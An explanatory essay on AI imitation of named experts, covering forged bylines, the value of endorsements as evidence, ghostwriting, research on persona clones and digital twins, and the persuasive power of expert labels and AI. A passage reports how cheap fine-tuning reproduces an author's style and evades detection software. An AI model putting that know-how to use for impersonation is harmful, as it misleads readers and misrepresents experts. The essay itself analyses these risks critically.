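# AI Imitation of Real Experts and the Risks of Borrowed Authority

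## What borrowed authority is and why an expert's word counts

Borrowed authority is the credibility that a message gains from an expert who neither made nor approved it. The practice is much older than computers, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made one form of it, called voice imitation, very easy. Given samples of a person's writing, or sometimes just the name of someone widely published, a model can produce new text that resembles the way that person writes and argues. Often a sponsor pays for the text to defend a position or promote a product, and readers may think that an independent expert reached a conclusion that the sponsor chose.

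There are real cases involving real doctors and products, but the parts are easier to separate in an invented one. A trade association of solvent makers wants the public to think well of a degreaser that regulators are reviewing. It hires an agency, which asks a language model for an essay concluding that the degreaser is safe for home use, written in the style of Ruth Calder, a university toxicologist who has published work on solvents for thirty years. A health website publishes the essay under Calder's name without mentioning the association. Calder knows nothing about it.

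### Four acts in one essay

The model imitated Calder's style. The agency attached her name, the essay credited her with a view of the degreaser that she has never expressed, and the website left out who paid. People tend to treat these four acts as one because the worst cases combine them, but each can happen without the others.

Suppose the association publishes the same essay on its own site under the name of its director, who likes Calder's short sentences and her habit of opening with the dose. This version only imitates Calder's style. A reader who knows her prose well might feel oddly reassured by it, but there is little harm beyond that.

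Now suppose the agency writes in bland, impersonal prose, summarises Calder's published findings accurately, states at the top that the association paid, and then prints her byline without asking. The views are hers and the funding is disclosed, but the byline is still false because she neither wrote nor approved the text. She has lost the choice of whether to speak and whom to be associated with, and readers wrongly believe that she thought the occasion worth her signature.

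A writer can falsely attribute a view to an expert without using her byline or even her name. The director could sign an essay, disclose its funding, and still write that "the toxicologist who led the state's solvent survey" now considers the degreaser safe. Everyone in the field knows who that is. If she has never said so, the director has invented an opinion for her, even without imitating her style.

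An expert can hide who paid her without using AI or imitation. Calder could write and sign the essay herself, believe every line, and take the association's fee without disclosing it. Readers would be right about who wrote the essay but would still lack a fact that affects how far they should trust her.

### Choosing between experts without being one

A reader of the essay cannot test the degreaser. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Most writers since the philosopher Alvin Goldman have framed it as he did in *Experts* (2001). Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson can only rely on an expert blindly. Goldman disagrees, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

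Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which the novice can. "This degreaser does no harm to the liver at household doses" is esoteric for nearly everyone. So the novice has to look at the experts instead, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rivals:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
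- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

The forged essay counterfeits credentials and track record most completely, and it needs only the expert's name to do so. Goldman thinks the track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge at first (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000, laypeople could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day everyone there will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown an expertise that laypeople can verify. Calder's record might be a string of early warnings about solvents that later proved correct. A careful reader who looks her up will find the warnings, the degrees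 and the university post, all of them real, and will become more confident in the forgery.

When a language model imitates an expert's arguments, it copies the way the expert argues. Goldman allows a novice to infer expertise from how someone argues, for instance when one side answers every objection and the other cannot, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A language model can produce the same polish on request, and it probably persuades people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to AI output, cites research in which people judging witnesses relied on the witness's confidence even when the testimony contradicted itself.

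Agreement is also easy to fake, since the opinion invented for Calder makes it look as if one more toxicologist supports the association. Journalists deciding whom to quote face the same problem as other laypeople. They depend on what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls meta-expertise, the ability to judge who counts as an expert in a field without being one, and a real professor's name is just what they look for.

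With interests, the essay conceals evidence rather than forging it. *Living with Ignorance*, which is about dealing with experts, discusses cases where an expert's interests do not fully match the layperson's. The mismatch is a reason for caution even if the expert is honest, and it can be a strong one. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A university toxicologist's byline removes the caution that a trade association's would have prompted.

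Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can do little with the five kinds of evidence. In lasting disputes, both sides have smooth debaters and people with excellent credentials, and each side accuses the other of being bought. It also takes real knowledge of a field to judge whether its experts agree for good reasons or merely follow one another. Levy thinks people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If that is right, a forged name does more damage than Goldman's account would suggest, because it exploits the one way laypeople can use those criteria. A reader who trusts Calder on solvents in general will extend that trust to a claim about this solvent made in her name, even though she never spoke about it.

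The same argument offers some comfort. Levy is pessimistic about questions like whether the degreaser is safe, but whether Calder wrote the essay is an exoteric question. Anyone can settle it by asking her, though the forgery relies on hardly anyone doing so.

### What an endorsement is worth

The weight of an expert's word can be put as a number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert who has examined a product endorses it with probability 0.9 if it works and with probability 0.1 if it is useless. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then says:

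odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A reader who gave the product a 20% chance of working started with odds of 1 to 4. The endorsement multiplies those odds by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), which makes them 9 to 4, or about 69%. A reader who started at 50% ends at 90%, and one who started at 1% ends at only about 8%. The 0.9 and 0.1 are made up for illustration, but the same calculation works for any pair of probabilities.

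An endorsement's value as evidence comes entirely from the difference between the two probabilities. An expert who endorses everything has a ratio of 1, so their endorsement should not change anyone's mind. The same is true of the essay about the degreaser, partly because of how a language model works. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. To write, the program computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A later stage, reinforcement learning, strengthens the kinds of answer that score well with human or automated graders. Putting Calder's name or papers into the request makes the words she would tend to use more probable.

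*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* contrasts this with people, who use language because they intend to communicate something. The point about the essay doesn't depend on that contrast. Current models can work through evidence, and one asked an open question about the degreaser might well give a sound answer. But the agency ordered a favourable essay and would have received one whether or not the degreaser was safe. The essay's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader's odds should stay at 1 to 4. A reader who thinks the essay is Calder's own view multiplies the odds by 9 and ends at 69%, having learnt nothing about the degreaser. As forgeries spread, genuine endorsements also become weaker evidence.

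The damage grows with numbers. Goldman works out what a second expert's agreement adds when the first, X, already believes a hypothesis H. The combined ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by this one:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Y's opinion adds nothing if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. If Y repeats whatever X says, for example, both probabilities are 1. Suppose the association orders two more essays, in the manner of two other toxicologists. A reader who takes the three essays for separate judgements multiplies the odds by 9 three times, or 729 in total, and goes from 20% to above 99%. The correct multiplier is still 1. Three requests to a model are enough to imitate an agreement that would take three real toxicologists years of separate work to reach.

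Payment can also lower the likelihood ratio of a real expert's word, and the cancer-drug figures show roughly how much. Assume that half the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Since only 5% of the company-sponsored studies reached one, they must have missed at least 90% of the bad drugs, even if they passed every good one. That caps their ratio at about 1.1. By the same calculation, the ratio for the nonprofit-sponsored studies could be as high as about 4. The half is only an assumption, and companies may pay for studies of drugs that they expect to do well, which would narrow the gap. Still, a reader who knows who paid for a study can make some correction of this kind, which isn't possible for a reader of the essay under Calder's name.

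The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says it matters who wrote an essay, even if a machine could have produced the same words, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). People have limited time and ability to check what they read, so the fact that an expert produced a text is itself evidence that it deserves attention. Dale E. Miller replied in the comments that once a leading journal has published a paper, it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. That seems right where some other filter has done the checking, but the health website had no such filter.

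### Ghostwriting and parody

Many people sign words they did not write, and usually nobody minds. Knapp and Hulbert (2017), in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, define ghostwriting as one person writing for another, who takes the credit, where both agree that the writer will stay invisible. That agreement separates ghostwriting from plagiarism, and also from the essay about the degreaser, since Calder made no such agreement.

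In the accepted version, the named person reads the draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for the result. This way the text still depends on the expert's judgement. If Calder had read the essay and thought the degreaser dangerous, she would have refused to sign, so her signature would still be more likely if the degreaser were safe than if it were not. How much of the 9 remains depends on how carefully she reads. Knapp and Hulbert recount that during the 1920 US presidential campaign, Warren Harding stopped mid-speech to tell the audience that he had not written the speech and did not believe what he had just said. Schwitzgebel worries about a less obvious failure, in which an expert approves a draft too readily and leaves in an approximate word they would never have chosen themselves.

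Some critics object even to the careful version. Ernest Bormann argued in 1961 that a speech that displays the wit and learning of the speaker's assistants deceives the audience about the speaker. Knapp and Hulbert prefer to judge case by case, asking among other things whose interests are at stake and whether the audience would feel misled if it knew. A president's speech does fairly well by that test, because few listeners suppose that the president chose every word, but a scientific safety review does worse.

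Medical journals therefore define authorship more strictly. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to meet four conditions: contributing substantially to the work, drafting or critically revising the text, approving the final version, and being accountable for the whole work. It excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for what they produce. It also advises editors to require written permission from people thanked in a paper, since the thanks may imply that they endorse its conclusions.

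A signature on a scientific paper can stand for less than readers assume, as a dispute over the weed killer Roundup shows. In 2000, three outside scientists signed a review finding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that internal emails, which came out in a 2017 lawsuit, indicated that staff of Monsanto, Roundup's maker, had done the writing. One employee recalled an arrangement in which the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The journal retracted the review in late 2025 because of its unacknowledged co-writers and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. By then, other papers had cited it 614 times.

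Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgments disclosed the company's part. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, asks the journal to reverse its decision. Their group of 66 researchers contends that nobody has shown a scientific weakness that would justify retraction, and the editor has refused to reverse it, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the complaint is about who wrote the review and who had a stake in it. It was never that Monsanto used the three names without permission, so this is not borrowed authority in the strict sense. The complaint would stand even if the review's conclusion were correct, because readers thought they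 had three outside judgements when they may have had mainly the company's own.

Labelled parody is the opposite case. A satirical magazine could print a column, under a heading that says satire, in which "Ruth Calder" recommends the degreaser as a salad dressing. The column uses her name, copies her style and gives her an opinion she would be horrified to hold, but it doesn't change what any reader believes about the degreaser, because nobody takes it for her testimony. That protection lasts only while the heading stays attached. If someone pastes a milder joke into a forum without its heading, the next reader sees an ordinary forgery.

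## How a model takes on an expert's voice and where the views go wrong

To forge the degreaser essay, the agency needs prose that passes for Calder's, which it can get from a language model in three general ways. Prompting puts samples of her writing into the request. Retrieval uses a program to look up relevant passages of her work for each new question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on her published work. These methods can now copy how a person writes, sometimes very well. They are much less reliable at reproducing what the person thinks, which is what readers care about when they see a toxicologist's name.

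### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model imitate an expert. For a widely published author, the name may be enough, because the model's training text probably included the author's work. For anyone else, the prompt has to include some of their writing. The output usually has the person's most noticeable habits but otherwise reads like the model's own writing.

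*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate private individuals. In the study, 114 people chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a program imitating that person, then guessed which it was. The best prompted model, a version of Claude, passed as the person in 25% of its conversations, and GPT-4o passed in 5%. The guessers judged real people to be real only 71% of the time. The prompted replies were too polished and much too enthusiastic, even when they had the personal details right. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to copy the styles of everyday authors from a few samples.

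With retrieval, a program cuts the expert's papers, talks and interviews into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to each question, and adds them to the request. The model can then draw on the expert's own words on the subject, so its answer is more likely to match what the expert has said. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the methods on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Retrieval, and a related method that stores memories of past conversations, did better on questions of opinion and preference. Fine-tuning did better on everyday chat, where tone matters most, and combinations of the two did better than either alone.

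When the library has nothing on the question, retrieval may return a passage on a related topic, and the model will answer from that. Old material also causes problems. In tests by Guo and colleagues, messages more than about eight years old slightly hurt the imitation, probably because they no longer matched how the volunteer wrote. If an expert changed her mind five years ago, most of her library may reflect her old view. Shi and colleagues also saw models insert remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

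Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its next-word training on one person's work, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to favour that person's choices. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how this affects literary style. Writers with graduate degrees in creative writing and three AI models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers with the same training then compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing which ones people had written.

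When the models worked only from prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations. They chose the machine's excerpt as more faithful to the author's style in about 29% of pairs (odds ratio 0.16). After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors, that share rose to about 74% (odds ratio 8.16). General readers, who had shown no preference on style before, chose the fine-tuned excerpts in 80% of pairs. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers and calls the process "style extraction".

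These results are about style and quality. The human writers and the models both worked from detailed instructions about what the excerpt should contain, so nobody tested whether a model would choose to say what the author would have said. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes changed topic abruptly or switched opinions in the middle of a conversation. Even so, a small open model with fine-tuning and a memory of past conversations passed as the real person 44% of the time. A version trained on only 500 examples did about as well as the best prompted model, for less than $5 of computing.

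### Why published experts are easier to copy

Guo and colleagues needed a volunteer willing to hand over ten years of private messages, but nobody has to ask Calder for her papers. Deng and Liu argue in *The Relic Condition* (2026) that scholars are especially exposed because their most valuable work is public, structured and repetitive. A scholar's solo books and articles show what she counts as evidence, whom she cites and which arguments she returns to, and peer review pushes her to be consistent in all three.

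Researchers built bots to imitate two scholars of cultural heritage. Working only from each scholar's publications, about 1,742 pages in one case, they identified the scholar's habits of reasoning and turned them into a very detailed prompt for a general-purpose model. Three senior academics assessed the bots on peer review, student supervision and lecturing, and placed both at or above Senior Lecturer level in the Australian system. The reviewers also described the bots as having different strengths, which matched those of the scholars they imitated.

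Deng and Liu present this as an existence proof from a single subfield. It also doesn't show that the bots faithfully copied the scholars. The assessors judged whether the bots did good academic work, and a bot could do excellent work while reaching conclusions the scholar would dispute.

An expert such as Calder is also easier to imitate convincingly because most of her readers, including nearly everyone who reads a health website, have never met her. Guo and colleagues showed the same sets of real and simulated replies to seven friends of their volunteer and to five strangers who had only a short profile. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's real replies first, while the strangers ranked one of the simulations above the real replies.

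A model may not need a very large body of work to imitate an expert's voice. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no link between how much text they had for an author and how often readers preferred the imitation. Their authors had all published books, so the result is weak evidence about someone with three articles, but it suggests that a model could imitate mid-career specialists and not only Nobel laureates.

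### The Dennett experiment

Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that it matters who wrote an essay, had earlier helped run the best-known test of this kind on a real thinker. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett cooperated and supplied the texts, 15 books and 269 articles. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

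The researchers asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and he wrote short answers. They then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality.

Readers saw five answers to each question and tried to pick Dennett's, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing. The researchers expected specialists in his work to be right at least 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part averaged 51%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were asked only which answer came from a human philosopher. They averaged 1.2 out of 5, or 24%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

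Some of the specialists' success came from Dennett's use of first names. He called his fellow philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames, and the specialists did best on the two questions where this difference appeared.

The specialists did worst on the question of whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them. Only 5 of the 25 specialists picked that answer, while 11 picked a machine-written answer saying that some existing robots probably have beliefs already. Dennett's early work does invite a generous view of beliefs in machines, so the machine's answer was closer to his collected works than his own was. He said afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, since he did regard chess computers as very limited agents. Even a model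 that is faithful to an expert's published work can mislead someone who wants to know what the expert thinks today.

The model also got a publication date wrong. One answer described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as due out next year, although it came out in 2003, and one specialist chose that answer as Dennett's own.

### The Personal Imitation Game

The Dennett readers could not ask follow-up questions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) let judges do so and used judges who knew the target. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an imitator. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then the interrogator says which player is real. When friends played it among themselves, the interrogator was right in 17 of 30 rounds, so even people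 who know each other well find the game hard.

The researchers then built a program to imitate the lead author. It used prompting and retrieval, without fine-tuning, and drew on about 434,000 messages from his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends took part without knowing that one of the players was a machine. In ten rounds, the program played against a human friend who tried to impersonate the author, and the interrogator judged the program to be the real author in seven. In twenty other rounds, the program played against the author himself, and interrogators correctly chose the author in 13.

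It is tempting to conclude that the program imitates the author better than his friends do and worse than he does, but the samples are too small for either claim. Suppose every interrogator had tossed a coin. There are 1,024 equally likely ways for ten tosses to fall, and 176 of them give seven or more heads. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 is

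2 × 176 / 1,024 ≈ 0.34

The same calculation for 13 out of 20 gives 0.26. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. That would have required at least 9 out of 10 or 15 out of 20.

That doesn't make the program indistinguishable from the author either. The 95% interval around the second result runs from 43% to 82%, so friends might be unable to tell the two apart, or they might spot the author four times in five. The author was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two chats at once. But the program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired, and a current model might do better.

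The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The program exaggerated the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same opening phrase. It also rarely disagreed. One interrogator called a player incompetent, got no reply, and said that the real author "would've pushed back". The researchers think their instruction to stay on topic may be partly to blame. Rarely disagreeing would be a serious fault in an expert clone, because an endorsement from Calder is only worth something if she would sometimes refuse to give it.

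### How well a copy predicts opinions

Ten minutes of chat about an elephant reveals little about whether the copy's opinions match the original person's. Survey researchers have measured that more directly with "digital twins", models that use data about a particular person to answer questions as that person. The largest test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. It then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

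The twins scored 74.8% on accuracy, which measures how close their answers come to their humans' answers on the scale provided. Random answers scored 62.9%, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation across people is more revealing because it shows whether a twin's answers are high or low when its human's are. It averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The twins therefore account for about 4% of the differences between people, which is the square of the correlation.

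Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins resemble one another too much. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they stood for.
- Stereotyping: when twins do differ, they lean on demographics. A twin with all 500 answers behaved much like one that had only facts such as age, education and party.
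- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people than the humans were, and also friendlier to technology. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, for example.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and made too few human mistakes, even when imitating people who make plenty.

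*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives an example of the last of these. In a vaccine scenario where roughly 45% of people typically refuse, digital twins built on five different models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

In August 2026 Ahn, Mao and Lee, in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out why twins can score well and still miss the person. They split each answer into four parts:

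answer = average answer to the question + the person's general leaning + the person's particular view on this question + noise

For Calder, the average answer would be what toxicologists typically say about the degreaser. Her general leaning might be that she is more cautious than most about everything. Her particular view is whatever she thinks about this product beyond those two, and it's what a reader wants from her that a textbook can't provide.

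People answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable opinion from noise. Of the differences between people, 61% were stable, and nearly all of that (55 of the 61 points) consisted of particular views on particular questions. The models recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Giving everyone the average human answer was more accurate than using the models in all four datasets.

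Fine-tuning on human answers made this worse. In one dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers became almost as varied as those of real people, but it recovered less than half as much of their particular views as before. It had learned how much people differ without learning which person holds which view. This is a concern because, in the literary results, fine-tuning also produces the most convincing prose.

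Newer models have not yet closed the gap. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best results from the older GPT-4.1. A fairer objection is that survey participants aren't experts. A twin built from personality tests has little information for answering a question about online advertising, whereas Calder has written about solvents for thirty years. Ahn and colleagues did find that their models captured far more of people's particular views on ten policy questions than on the rest, though the researchers could not tell whether the other questions lacked useful background or the models had failed to use it.

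An expert's own writing seems to help a model imitate them most when it covers the subject in question. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the papers of 217 AI researchers and had models reason about each researcher's most recent topic. Another model then scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for consistency with the researcher's way of thinking. On whether the reasoning started from the researcher's usual premises, Qwen-3 scored 3.51 with none of the researcher's papers, 3.51 with their earlier papers on other topics, and 4.07 with papers on the new topic. Earlier papers did help a little with avoiding methods the researcher had criticised, raising the score from 3.62 to 3.83.

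So a clone of Calder should do best on the solvents she has studied most and worst on a new product. Unfortunately, sponsors most want endorsements for new products.

### A stance the expert rejects

The Dennett model made this kind of mistake on a moral question. When asked whether animals can suffer, it produced one answer that called it very unlikely that chimpanzees can, and compared treating them humanely to treating a stone well. Specialists rated the answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues agreed that it was nothing like him. Another answer, which called consciousness one of the universe's "great unmeasured forces", also got 1.2 from specialists, but ordinary participants gave it 3.59 for sounding like a real philosopher.

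With Calder the mistake could be harder to spot. Suppose she has published forty studies of solvents in factories, most of which find no liver damage below the legal workplace limit. She has also long objected to using that limit for homes, because she thinks a limit set for healthy adults on eight-hour shifts doesn't suit a toddler on a kitchen floor. She made this argument in a letter to a regulator and in two public talks, none of which is in the collection of papers the clone is based on.

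A user asks the clone whether the degreaser is safe at home. Retrieval finds the factory studies because they mention the same solvent and organ. The model opens with the dose, as Calder always does, and explains in short sentences that ten minutes of cleaning gives a small fraction of the workplace limit. It concludes that home use is safe. Every number it cites is correct and appears in her papers, but Calder rejects applying the factory results to home use. The clone added that step itself, as many other toxicologists would have.

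Suppose 80 out of 100 toxicologists would accept the workplace limit as a guide to home use, and Calder is one of the 20 who wouldn't. If a company built clones of all 100 and each clone gave the majority view, the company could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy while misrepresenting every dissenter. Calder's clone would also make toxicologists seem to agree more than they do, because it would present an objector as a supporter.

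A company could publish the same answer without anyone being dishonest, even if it had Calder's permission to build the clone and no sponsor.

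## What an expert's name adds to a message

Readers receive a text and a name whether an agency forges an essay by Ruth Calder or a company runs a clone of her with her permission. Models can now write persuasively without anyone's name, and using Calder's is risky for the agency because she may find out. How much more do readers believe the text because her name is on it?

Psychologists study this as source credibility, the weight people give a message because of who they think it comes from. They usually divide it into perceived expertise, whether the source seems to know the answer, and perceived trustworthiness, whether the source seems likely to give it honestly. The trade association's own chemist might match Calder on expertise but not on trustworthiness. A forged byline raises both, just as a real one does, because both depend on what readers believe about the author.

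### When readers lean on the name

According to the heuristic-systematic model, a long-standing theory in social psychology, people sometimes read systematically, weighing each argument, and sometimes heuristically, using a shortcut such as "experts are usually right". Credibility matters most when they use the shortcut, which they do more often when an argument is hard to judge or when they have little time or interest. Someone glancing at a health website before buying a degreaser probably has little time or interest and finds the arguments hard to judge.

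Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested a simple shortcut of this kind. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is old. Participants saw the comments labeled as written by a human, by an AI, or by both together, except for a control group that saw no label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

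Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to them. The human label therefore removed about two thirds of the penalty that readers otherwise gave to bad reasoning:

(3.35 − 2.40) / (3.84 − 2.40) ≈ 0.66

Participants also finished about three minutes sooner when they thought a human was the main author, which fits the idea that they were using a shortcut. They were no less confident in their ratings. But believing an author is human is very different from believing the author is a toxicologist, and the participants were judging logic, not deciding what to believe about a product.

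In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) gave 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements that software had assembled from new-age buzzwords. They attributed the statements to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the statements more credible when they were attributed to a scientist, and since the statements had no content, only the source could explain the difference.

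A title such as "Dr." or "MD" in the sender's display name can be enough to make a medical post more credible. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, where they showed 180 people posts in the style of the social network X. The sender's title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how far people's ratings moved. A link to a scientific source supporting the claim made no detectable difference, though a study of this size could have missed a small one.

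Li and colleagues also expressed the result as a weight, which is how far a reader moves from their own level of trust in a statement towards full trust:

new trust = old trust + weight × (1 − old trust)

Readers gave a weight of 0.183 to a sender with "Dr." in the name and 0.003 to a sender with no title. On average, readers started at about 0.54. A post from a "Dr." would move such a reader to 0.62, while the same post without the title would leave them at 0.54. The researchers then simulated social networks in which some accounts promoted the opposite of the experts' view. Stopping those accounts from posing as experts helped more than reducing their number.

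Trustworthiness matters as well as expertise. *Social Media for Public Health*, a guide to health campaigns, describes an experiment on Facebook with 1,489 adults. When a public figure they trusted had shared an article about diabetes, 51% found the article trustworthy, compared with 34% when they did not trust the person who shared it.

### When the text does most of the work

An expert's name has a different effect when people read a full argument that they can follow. The closest test of an expert label on AI-written text is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote messages supporting four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and each of 1,601 Americans read one. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing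 about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The "policy expert" label added 1.04 points compared with the AI label and about 1.15 compared with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants noticed the labels, and around nine in ten believed them. A modest effect is still possible, because the 95% interval for the expert label's advantage over the AI label extends to 2.89 points, almost a third of the messages' average effect.

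The study's design also made it hard for the label to add much. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and corrected the factual errors in the messages. One of the persuasive techniques they used in the messages was expert endorsement, so even readers who saw no label read an appeal to experts. A sponsor can make the same appeal without naming anyone, by using a phrase like "toxicologists agree".

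Nahar and colleagues found that a label helped bad arguments and made no difference to good ones, which may explain why labels did so little for GPT-4o's well-supported messages. If so, Calder's name would add least when the case for the degreaser is strong. This is a guess based on two studies with different outcomes, and Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which ratings of a message's quality did not match how persuasive it was.

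### Real names

Unlike the researchers behind the experiments described so far, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) tested AI imitations of real, named people in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*. They had an early version of ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the politicians, journalists, doctors and others who had been on the panel. A sample of 948 people in Britain rated the AI answers as more authentic than the real ones by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The gap shrank to 0.22 when people saw both answers side by side.

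The participants paid some attention to whether the words suited the speaker. When the researchers put a random public figure's name on a real answer, participants rated it 0.46 standard deviations less authentic. But they were poor at noticing a change of view. They judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from what the person had really said, and this judgment was almost unrelated to how authentic they found an answer. The model had also dropped nearly all the hedges, such as "I think", that the real speakers used. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, and the study measured whether people found the answers authentic, not whether the answers persuaded them.

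An expert's name can make people more willing to share a message. *The effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing* (Abu-Akel, Spitz and West, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 12,194 people in six countries saw a message recommending social distancing. Some versions said it was supported by the immunologist Anthony Fauci, a leading member of the country's government, the actor Tom Hanks or the media personality Kim Kardashian. People were most willing to share the message when Fauci supported it, followed by the government figure and then the celebrities. All the endorsements were genuine, and the study recorded what people said they would share, not what they actually shared.

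### Persuasion without a name

Language models can be more persuasive than people paid to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired quiz takers with a partner who tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. When the suggested answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, which the researchers attributed to people discovering that it was unreliable.

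Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The persuader was always a stranger, and participants did not know whether it was a person or a machine.

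The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI beat them by another 4.6 points. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

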